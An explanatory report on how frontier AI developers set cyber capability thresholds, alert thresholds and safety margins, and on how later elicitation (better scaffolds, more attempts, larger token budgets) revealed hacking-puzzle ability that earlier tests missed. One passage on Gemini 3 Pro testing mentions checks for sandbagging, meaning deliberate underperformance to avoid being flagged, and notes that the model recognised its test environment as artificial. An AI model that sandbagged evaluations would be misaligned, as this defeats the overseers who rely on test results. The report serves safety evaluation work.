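# Safety margins and alert thresholds below the cyber capability thresholds of frontier AI models

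## What alert thresholds and safety margins are for

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models explains how it will detect and control the risk that a model causes severe harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each have one. All six belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes much the same pattern across their policies. The developer identifies the severe risks, sets thresholds, assesses its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. All six firms include help with cyberattacks among the risks.

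Most of the thresholds are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer says a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Limiting capability is a compromise between limiting training computation, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected with danger, and limiting risk itself, which would be the most direct approach if anyone could reliably estimate the likelihood and size of future attacks.

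The wording differs from firm to firm. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind calls its formal thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches the cyber CCL, Cyber Uplift Level 1, when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI. OpenAI had two cyber thresholds in January 2026, High and Critical. High covers, among other things, a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anthropic's definition at that time referred to significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks.

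All of these definitions describe consequences outside the laboratory: what an attacker gains, and how much harm follows.

### Why a developer cannot simply test for the threshold

Full assessments happen only from time to time. Google DeepMind carries one out before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions of the same model, its staff first do a simpler check of whether ability has risen materially, based on factors such as the version's size, origin and general benchmark scores. They repeat the full assessment only if they think the rise could undermine the case for release. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, developers instead do an assessment at least every six months and whenever a model has four times the effective compute of the last one assessed (effective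 compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms). Under either policy, the developer sometimes has only indirect evidence of a model's abilities.

The tests also measure the threshold only indirectly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the two are connected. Researchers took more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years and split each into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. For each attack, they asked one or two experts what every phase had cost, then estimated how much of the phase AI might foreseeably automate. The tests measure skills those phases depend on. To conclude from a test score that a model has reached the critical capability level (CCL), experts have to infer that the skill would make attacks cheaper and that cheaper attacks would do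 severe additional harm, and either inference could be wrong.

Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computation or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act in many steps. A model that fails at a task with a poor scaffold may succeed with a good one. Under METR's template, testers can therefore claim that a model cannot do something only if it still fails after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with full access to the model might make, including training it on harmful tasks and running several copies together.

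Few developers could be sure they had met that standard, and outsiders keep experimenting after pre-release testing ends. Google DeepMind accepts that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own assessors do, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. It makes one exception, for AI research, because it does not expect any outside group to work harder at that than Google does, but this reasoning does not extend to cyberattacks.

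### How the cyber tests work

The standard test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking puzzle in an isolated computer environment. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind some weakness, and the model solves the challenge by extracting it. A challenge might require the model to write a program that exploits a known flaw or to navigate an unfamiliar system.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's key skills benchmark in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take the most resources from attackers. They then assembled 50 challenges from an outside firm, Pattern Labs. The challenges are not public, which lowers the chance that a model was trained on the answers. An experimental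 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both "strawman" challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones, and one of the 12 hard ones, which require the skill of an experienced cybersecurity professional.

The testers run each challenge many times and count it as solved if the model succeeds at least once. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the challenge in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries on average (p = 0.02) would have an 18% chance with ten attempts, 78% with 75 and 98% with 200. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100, and the 2.0 models between 10 and 30. So a model can score high without being reliable, and scores for different generations are not strictly comparable, as the company acknowledges.

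The one-success rule is still a reasonable choice for a warning system, because an attacker who can retry freely also needs only one success. The argument is weaker for an attack on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Single puzzles don't test whether a model can join steps together, so developers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack in several stages. In version 2 of the key skills benchmark, for example, a model may have to scout the network, exploit a weakness to get in, map what lies behind it and carry out a second exploit before it reaches the flag. These tests are closer to a real operation, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the simulated networks usually have no human defenders, and that in capture-the-flag exercises the testers tell the model exactly what to look for. Both simplifications can make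 a model look more dangerous than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look less dangerous.

Tests can also saturate. Once a model solves nearly every challenge in a set, its score can hardly rise further, and the developer needs a harder test to find out how far the model is from the capability threshold.

### From a warning to safeguards

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL) because tests cannot measure exactly how close a model is to the CCL. Reaching the alert threshold is a warning that the model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The company can base the threshold on test results, expert judgment and other information.

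The sequence starts with an early warning evaluation, which tests for dangerous capability. Assessors compare the result with the alert threshold. If the model exceeds it, internal experts, and external ones where needed, assess more closely how near the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses. Their findings inform a response plan. Most such plans consist mainly of safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, verifying who they are, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

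If a model reaches the CCL itself, the requirements become stricter. The company must write a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the responsible internal body must accept it before external release. Google DeepMind (2025) says it normally applies these safeguards before a model reaches a CCL.

If the experts find the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the CCL, the company may instead respond by changing the alert threshold. Allowing this makes sense because a threshold that every new model crosses no longer works as a warning. But it also lets the developer move its own threshold after a model has crossed it. The newsletter frontierrisk makes a similar but broader complaint in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.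 The framework also allows for tightening. If progress is too fast for the existing distance, the company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds.

The safety margin is the distance between the warning level and the formal threshold. Google DeepMind also calls it a safety buffer. Its framework does not specify the size of the margin, though its glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

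METR's template shows what a stated margin would look like. It has the developer publish an early warning threshold, which is a benchmark score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and a best estimate of the score that a model with the ability would get. In a hypothetical case where the early warning threshold is five hard challenges out of twelve and the best estimate is nine, the margin is four challenges, and outsiders can ask whether that is enough.

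### What a margin has to cover

The width of the margin depends first on how much models improve before the next test. A model that scores just under the alert threshold may go months without another full assessment while the developer trains and releases better versions, so the margin has to be at least as wide as the improvement over that period. Google DeepMind singles out this purpose when it defines alert thresholds, and the earliest published margins were calculated for it in terms of computation and months.

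The margin also has to cover the elicitation gap, the difference between what the developer's tests showed and what others later obtain from the same model. A better scaffold or more attempts may be enough to open this gap without a new training run, so a developer cannot close it just by testing each new version promptly.

A safety margin also needs a separate allowance for errors in the tests. The challenges may miss a skill that matters, or a software fault may make a capable model fail. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's staff sampled records of the test runs and used automated checks for twelve kinds of failure, including broken tool calls and error messages from the test environment. They also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model to avoid being flagged as dangerous. They found no examples, but in some records the model recognised that its surroundings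 were artificial. Such checks reduce errors but don't eliminate them. The margin protects against the remaining errors that make a model look weaker than it is, while those that make it look stronger lead to an unnecessary alarm.

Finally, safeguards take time to build and test. METR's template requires developers to adopt them before a model acquires the hazardous ability, and to halt development if they cannot. If a developer finds out only after finishing a model that it has reached the threshold, the developer has to delay the release or go ahead with inadequate protection.

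These demands can add up. If a model falls just short of the alert threshold, the next assessment triggers the alert six months later, and the safeguards take another three months, the margin has to cover nine months of progress, plus the elicitation gap and test error. A developer that tests more often and prepares safeguards in advance shortens both waits and can justify a narrower margin, so the width of a margin is hard to judge without knowing the testing schedule and how ready the safeguards are.

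### Warnings, lower thresholds and unproven cases

People often confuse alert thresholds with lower formal thresholds, and confuse both with treating a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, the developer is committed to examining it more closely and making a plan. The threshold does not mark a level of harm, and the closer examination may be reassuring. Google DeepMind, for example, found that Gemini 3 Pro was above its cyber alert threshold but below the CCL.

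A lower formal threshold, by contrast, marks a level of capability that is dangerous in itself and has its own requirements. OpenAI's High threshold is below Critical, but a model at High needs safeguards because of what it can already do, however far it is from Critical. Microsoft similarly grades cyber risk as low, medium, high or critical. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe, though it set none for cyber. Such tiers can give useful warning of more dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they prompt action well before risk becomes intolerable. But developers set each tier according to how much harm a model could do at that level, so it may not leave enough time to prepare for the next one.

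Treating a model as having reached a threshold without proof is a rule about evidence and doesn't require a second, lower threshold. If Google DeepMind lacks the evidence to exclude that a model is at a CCL, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards on that basis. Anthropic has reasoned the same way about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) quotes the company as "unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards" (ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's levels of protection).

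The vocabulary adds to the confusion. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind uses "safety margin" for the allowance it makes for uncertainty when deciding whether a model has reached a CCL. That allowance concerns the model's current capability, whereas the alert threshold mainly concerns the capability a model may reach before the next assessment. The company combined the two ideas in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber CCL, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the passage in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Read literally, that expresses doubt about whether the model is near the CCL and leaves open whether the company thought the model might already have reached it.

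## 2023 to 2024: the first margins, stated in compute and months

Google DeepMind and Anthropic at first gave numerical safety margins, measured in effective compute, but both later stopped. A 6x buffer meant that tests should trigger an alert while a model still needed six times its effective compute to become dangerous. OpenAI also used effective compute, but only to decide when to test.

### What the first frameworks committed to

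In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

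Stopping training in time was difficult because developers train models in discrete sizes, and one step up can carry a model well past the level they meant to stop at. Testing a partly trained model also takes effort, and a serious test may be slow because it involves fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level that concerned it, and committed to run them after every 4x rise in effective compute, even mid-run. It aimed for a buffer of 6x effective compute, larger than the testing interval, so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. It also committed to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools that need no large new training run.

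Under the policy, if an alarm went off and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the alarm was justified. A test that had triggered more than 6x too early counted as overly conservative, and Anthropic could replace it, but only after publishing the change. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

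Anthropic also planned to stop offering a model to new customers if, after release, it turned out to be more capable than testers had found. It expected that "given the safety buffer" it would seldom have to withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic was therefore counting on the same 6x buffer to cover both growth between tests and capabilities the tests had missed.

None of this was specific to cyberattacks. Anthropic's first misuse tests covered biological weapons, and it said only that it expected to develop cyber tests with experts soon.

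OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough, the shortest interval of the three. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI defined cyber thresholds from the start, on a scale from low to critical. A model would be at High, for instance, if it could find and develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and did not say how far below them a warning should come.

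OpenAI relied on forecasting instead. Because some safeguards, such as hardening the company's own security, take time to put in place, its staff would study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale and report to management every month. A forecast alone could trigger restrictions. In one example scenario, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting and now project that a new model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would keep the remaining risk at High or below.

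OpenAI's example amounts to a six-month margin, which is well designed because it starts from an elicitation surprise and leaves time to prepare. But OpenAI did not commit to six months or any other minimum warning time, and a late or wrong forecast would leave less warning.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, with two cyber CCLs. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak defences, and the second if it could enable an amateur to make sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. The company aimed to test its models at every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. To cover the gap between tests, it planned to design early warning evaluations that gave "an adequate safety buffer".

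In a footnote explaining "adequate", Google DeepMind said it wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. Passing such a test triggers the alert. The buffer was therefore at least as large as the test interval, but the company did not promise a larger one. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to have both a formal cyber threshold and a numerical margin below it. The margin was still a statement of intent, since the company planned to have the framework working by early 2025.

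Google DeepMind also gave itself more options than Anthropic if a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready. It would pause deployment or development, or add protocols, such as more precise early warning tests, to ensure that no model reached a CCL unprotected. There is a decent argument for the second option, because a coarse test may trigger early and a finer one may show that the model is still far from the CCL. But the company could then respond to a warning by testing again while development continued.

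| Framework | When to test | Stated margin | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6x (an aim) | Pause training |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every 2x, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | No deployment above medium risk and no further development above high, counting safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6x, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | At least 6x or 3 months of fine-tuning | Hold deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests |

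### A rule for the size of the margin

None of the three companies published a formula for its margin. The rule below combines the reasons they gave, but the formula and most of the arithmetic are not theirs.

The terms are the four things a margin must cover, as described earlier: growth until the next test, further growth if development continues while staff prepare safeguards (the lead time OpenAI wrote about), the elicitation gap (Anthropic's case of the model already on sale) and test error.

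Effective compute grows by multiplication, so it is easiest to add these up on a logarithmic scale:

log(margin) ≥ growth rate × (test interval + preparation time) + elicitation gap + test error

Here the growth rate is the yearly increase in the logarithm of effective compute. The elicitation gap and the test error are also logarithms of compute multiples. If better prompting makes a model perform as though its developer had trained it with twice the effective compute, for example, the gap is log 2. In ordinary multiples, the margin must be at least

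G^(T + P) × E × U

where G is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, T and P are the test interval and preparation time in years, and E and U are the multiples for elicitation and error.

Anthropic estimated the growth rate in a footnote to the October 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It put growth in the computation behind frontier models at 4.2x a year from about 2018 to May 2024. It estimated that better algorithms contributed roughly another 2.8x a year and improvements after the main training run another 3x, for a combined rate of about 35x a year. The first two figures came from published work by the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic called the third an informal estimate. Anthropic used the total to define a "dramatic acceleration" in AI research, not to size a buffer.

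All these rates are estimates of past averages, so several values are worth trying. Rounding the first two up to 5x and 3x gives 15x a year. Doubling the figure for algorithms to 6x, to see how much the result depends on it, gives 30x.

| Assumed yearly growth | Effective compute after a year | Time to grow 4x | Time to grow 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.2x, algorithms 2.8x | 11.8x | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
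| Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 15x | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Compute 5x, algorithms 6x | 30x | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| Compute 4.2x, algorithms 2.8x, post-training 3x | 35x | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |

A margin of 6x corresponded to roughly six to nine months of progress, if progress was steady.

Most of the 6x buffer covered the wait between tests. With a test every 4x, Anthropic had 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5x left for everything else, which is about eight weeks of growth at 15x a year. Running the tests takes up part of that time. Anthropic said in its 2024 revision that a full round should ideally take about a month, and a month's growth at the same rate is 1.25x. That leaves 1.2x for preparing safeguards, the elicitation gap and test error together.

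Anthropic's promise to pause makes this look better. If a company stops training when a model crosses the alert threshold, its own progress stops and it can take as long as it needs over the safeguards, so P drops out of the rule. But a pause doesn't address the elicitation gap, because customers keep finding better ways to use models already on sale. At Anthropic's informal figure of 3x a year, post-training improvements alone would use up 1.5x in about four and a half months.

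Google DeepMind's numbers were tighter still. A test every 6x and a buffer of 6x leave no slack. In the worst case, a model is just under the warning level at one test and has already reached the CCL by the next, when the alert is triggered. The company's wording offered some protection, since it wanted to be *confident* that the alert would come *before* the 6x point, and a cautious designer would then build tests that triggered earlier. It also counted any fine-tuning and scaffolding that it could reasonably foresee as part of a model's capability, which moves some of the elicitation gap out of the margin and into the definition of the threshold. But it didn't specify how much earlier the alert should come or how much fine-tuning was foreseeable.

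The three-month tests help more than the compute intervals suggest. At 15x a year, effective compute grows by just under 2x in three months, so a developer that tested its newest model every quarter would have about 3x of a 6x buffer left. But progress is uneven, and a company that trains its next flagship model with ten times the effective compute of the last one passes through the whole 6x during a single run. Tests in the middle of the run are then the only protection, and Anthropic warned that a model at that stage may look weaker than it will be after later fine-tuning.

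In the earlier example, a margin that covered the time between tests, the time to build safeguards, better elicitation and test error would be about 23x, nearly four times what Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in mind. The example has six months between tests and three to build safeguards, and growth of 15x a year over those nine months comes to 7.6x. The rest of the margin assumes, for illustration, that better elicitation is worth another 2x and test error 1.5x.

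With the same allowances, a 6x margin leaves room for only 2x of growth, which takes about three months at 15x a year. If building the safeguards takes three months, no time is left for the interval between tests. But a 6x margin could have worked for a developer that had its safeguards ready beforehand and tested at every doubling, the interval OpenAI chose, provided that elicitation gains stayed modest. Later measurements of those gains help show whether the 2x allowed for them was a reasonable guess.

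### The case for counting in compute

Compute had a great practical advantage over benchmark scores because a developer knows it in advance, while a score is available only after a test. The company decides how much compute to use before a training run starts and can track the total during the run, so it can schedule tests before anyone has seen what the model can do.

Compute also seemed useful for prediction because researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls regularly as its size, training data and computation grow. Google DeepMind relied on these laws to combine all three with algorithmic progress in one measure, effective compute, and estimated that a 6x rise in it corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. A company can use such a measure to compare models that it built in quite different ways.

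METR's template describes a strict version of the idea. A developer works out how performance on dangerous tasks changes with training compute. Before each increase in scale, it writes a safety case arguing that the increase will not carry the model past a threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards. The case states how much more scaling would be safe, and an outside organisation has to approve it. The developer may then train up to the approved amount of compute and has to make a new case before going further.

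### Where the scale broke down

To place a test 6x below a threshold, a developer has to know how much effective compute a model at the threshold would have. No one had trained such a model, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind had to guess the figure. They could measure the gap between tests from the compute of the models they had, but they could not measure the margin, although they expressed both in the same unit.

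It was also unclear whether effective compute tracked the right abilities. In 2023 Anthropic proposed to follow it through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. This loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a small fall could come with a large gain in the ability attackers need, which is finding and exploiting flaws, or with no gain. A year later Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data closer to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric.

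Post-training was a problem from the beginning, and the three-month tests show that the companies knew it. In 2024 Anthropic explained that it measured post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The margin was therefore stated in both compute and months, with only an informal guess of 3x a year to convert between them.

Reasoning models made these margins even less reliable. Such models learn, mainly through trial and error after the main training run, to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites advances in reasoning as one reason for revising the company's policy, because they could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". These advances also led OpenAI to release better models more often. A rule that requires a test whenever training compute doubles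 may not trigger one if a model improves sharply with little extra training. Users can also often get more out of a reasoning model by letting it work for longer, which doesn't change its training compute.

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined effective compute as roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed without any improvements in technique. On that definition, a reasoning method that makes a model much better also raises its effective compute by a large factor, so a test falls due. But if developers have to test a model to find out its effective compute, they can no longer use effective compute to decide when to test, which was what made it attractive.

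### What took its place

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in October 2024, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about "the precise buffer we should require". It kept a 4x rise in effective compute as one trigger for a full assessment, now measured on the model as it stands after the main training run. It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, saying that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods.

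Anthropic required an argument rather than a numerical margin. Before deciding that a model could keep its existing safeguards, staff had to map the likely routes to harm, test for the skills those routes needed, show that a realistic attacker could not draw out much more capability, and informally forecast how far results would improve before the next round of testing. They also had to leave headroom in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it in the following months. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic treated it as having crossed. If a model was just below a threshold, the responsible officer could allow less than the usual 4x of further training.

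This improves on the 2023 policy in several ways. Testers are expected to consider elicitation and future progress explicitly, and the company bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's admission about the buffer was also honest. But uncertainty about the right size of a margin is a reason to make it larger or to publish a range, and Anthropic did neither.

The longer calendar interval also allowed more growth between tests, which would have been clear if the new policy had stated a buffer. Suppose both triggers are about to fire, so effective compute has grown by almost 4x and almost the full calendar interval has passed. On Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year for post-training, three months adds a factor of 1.3 and six months a factor of 1.7. Total growth between tests is then up to 5.3x on the old schedule and 6.9x on the new one. The old 6x buffer would have just covered the first but not the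 second.

The change went further for cyberattacks. Anthropic set no capability threshold for cyber operations in 2024, so there was nothing to measure a margin from. It instead listed them as a capability under "ongoing assessment", with tests either before or after a model's release. It thought the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, partly because the same skills might also help defenders.

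Google DeepMind kept the idea of a buffer. Version 2.0 of its framework, from 2025, introduced the name "alert threshold" and the option of testing more often or moving the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. The company still has this option, which expresses the growth term of the sizing rule in words. An outsider would need to know the size of the buffer and the rate of progress the company had assumed to check whether it had followed the rule.

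Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs every frontier model it plans to release through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed beforehand that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The tests also cover agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI acknowledged that any single attempt at elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do in the real world, and said that its assessments took this uncertainty into account. It did not say how far below High or Critical an indicative threshold should lie to allow for it.

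## 2023 to 2026: how much capability was found after a model had been tested

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer setting a safety margin needs to know how far the model's true capability may exceed its score. Researchers have been trying to measure this gap since 2023, and their results range from almost nothing to about a year of progress. Much of the variation comes from how hard the first testers had tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

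### Early estimates in training compute

Tools, prompts and fine-tuning improve a model on different tasks, which makes their effects hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts each improvement into training compute. Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

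Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers rather than running their own experiments. They mostly looked for small models that beat larger ones with the help of a technique, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the training compute, so the gain was more than 20x. A scaffold called LATS, which has the model explore many sequences of actions, let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, for a gain of more than 10x. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, though some techniques made a model take much more compute to run (about 80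 times as much for LATS).

By these figures, a single good technique could use up the whole 6x buffer at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer for this reason. But the figures are probably inflated. Researchers tend to report the tests that show their technique at its best. The ratio also becomes very large on tests where extra training barely helps, and one estimate for mathematics came out at 1.2 million, which is not believable. Gains from different techniques probably don't multiply in full, and many techniques help with only one kind of task. None of the tests in the survey's summary involved hacking.

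A developer may also have already used the best techniques by the time it tests a model. On 195 general agent tasks, for example, GPT-4's success rate was about 5% after its main training run and 30% after OpenAI's further training. Outsiders then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model to choose between possible actions. This raised the rate to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. The outsiders could not retrain the model freely, and hardly any of the tasks were about cybersecurity. Still, if most of the gain comes before a competent developer runs its tests, others will find much less additional capability than one would expect from the survey's multiples.

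### Better agents for hacking puzzles

In the best-known cyber case, Google DeepMind researchers reported in early 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 challenges (29%) from InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles at high-school level. By the end of the year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group outside the big developers, had solved 81 of 85 (95%) in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

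That comparison is unfair to Google DeepMind, because the Palisade team used newer models from OpenAI and a slightly different selection of puzzles. The team's results with a single model, GPT-4o, are more useful. It solved 30% of the puzzles with a basic agent and one attempt at each, 50% with ten attempts, and 92% with a redesigned agent and five attempts.

The redesign was fairly ordinary. The team gave the model a full record of its earlier steps, let it take more steps, installed software that models had tried to use, and prompted it to reason before acting and to plan partway through. With any one of these changes undone, the strongest version of the agent solved at most eight fewer of the 85 puzzles, so the gain did not depend on a single change.

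OpenAI's models may have seen some of the answers in training. When the team told an agent to guess the flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right. Memorised answers would raise the scores, but they can't easily explain the whole improvement, because the same model scored only 30% with the basic agent. The puzzles are also easy, which is a more serious problem. The redesign may have removed obstacles to solving simple problems, and may help much less with hard ones.

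Google DeepMind's later practice of giving a model between 10 and 100 attempts at each challenge would have revealed the rise from 30% to 50%. It would not, by itself, have revealed the other 42 points, which came from better software around the model. Google's security researchers had already used such software, a scaffold called Project Naptime, to raise scores on two of Meta's tests for exploiting software flaws from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%, as Turtayev and colleagues recount.

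If one team can miss so much, a developer might ask many teams to try. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions that Palisade opened to AI agents in March 2025. For the first, Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes and chose 20 challenges, expecting an AI agent to solve about half. Four of the seven agents each solved 19. Of these four, one took a team about 500 hours to design, another took one person 17 hours, and a third was Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with a prompt for hacking puzzles.

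Part of the surprise came from a poor forecast. The agent that Palisade had used to set the difficulty solved 14 challenges in the competition, not the ten it was forecast to solve. The best agents beat it by five, a large gap but only about half the gap between the forecast and the result. A team from a frontier AI developer was among the four, which suggests that developers can match good outsiders on puzzles like these, but the test was too easy to show whether developers could do better.

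In the second competition, which had 62 challenges, the best agent solved 20, and the other three, all Palisade's, solved five, three and two. Palisade's software was not built to communicate with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Claude Code had been among the best agents a week earlier, but a tester who saw only the five challenges it solved here could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill. The agents differed in more than their scaffolds, so the tenfold range isn't a clean measure of elicitation, but it does show that a mismatch between the software and the test can greatly lower a score.

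### What a small budget buys

Attackers can also improve an agent without new ideas of their own, by using more computing time. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an agent can improve with eight hours on one high-end chip, which costs less than $36. The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small, freely downloadable model, and 36 of the InterCode-CTF puzzles. The attacker gets no help from experts or a stronger model, but a hacking agent can still improve because it can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

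The study tested five methods: more attempts, more steps per attempt, having the model revise its instructions after each failure, training the model on its own successes, and having the model redesign its own scaffold. The agent began with a 58% success rate on a single attempt. Revising the instructions worked best within the budget, improving the success rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. Training on just 33 successful runs also helped, but longer training on them made the model's attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeating them.

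The headline figure overstates how much capability a developer's tests would miss, because its baseline is one attempt and developers were already allowing many. Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini and 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so those tests would already include much of the gain. But neither company's tests, by the same account, had the model revise its instructions, train on its successes or redesign its scaffold. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has.

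Wei and colleagues also distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program, from live targets that change with each attempt. Against a live target, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more resources than retrying. The elicitation gap is therefore probably wider for finding flaws offline than for breaking into a defended network, and a single margin for cyber capability has to cover both.

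### Longer runs

Until late 2025, testers had a decent reason to stop a run early, because most models got stuck and gained little from more time. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, found that this was changing. AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills, gave models much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt and provided a tool that condensed the record of earlier steps so the model could keep track of them.

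Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models from November 2025 gained more from larger budgets than older models did. AISI and Irregular warn that their samples were too small to give precise success rates and that they could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

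In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how token budget affects a model's 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. On the trend line for frontier models, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

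The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the set, which AISI says would take a person 12 hours. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the set is close to saturated. This doesn't mean the gap has closed, because the trend in time horizons over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that kept its old token limit would therefore have missed more capability with each generation.

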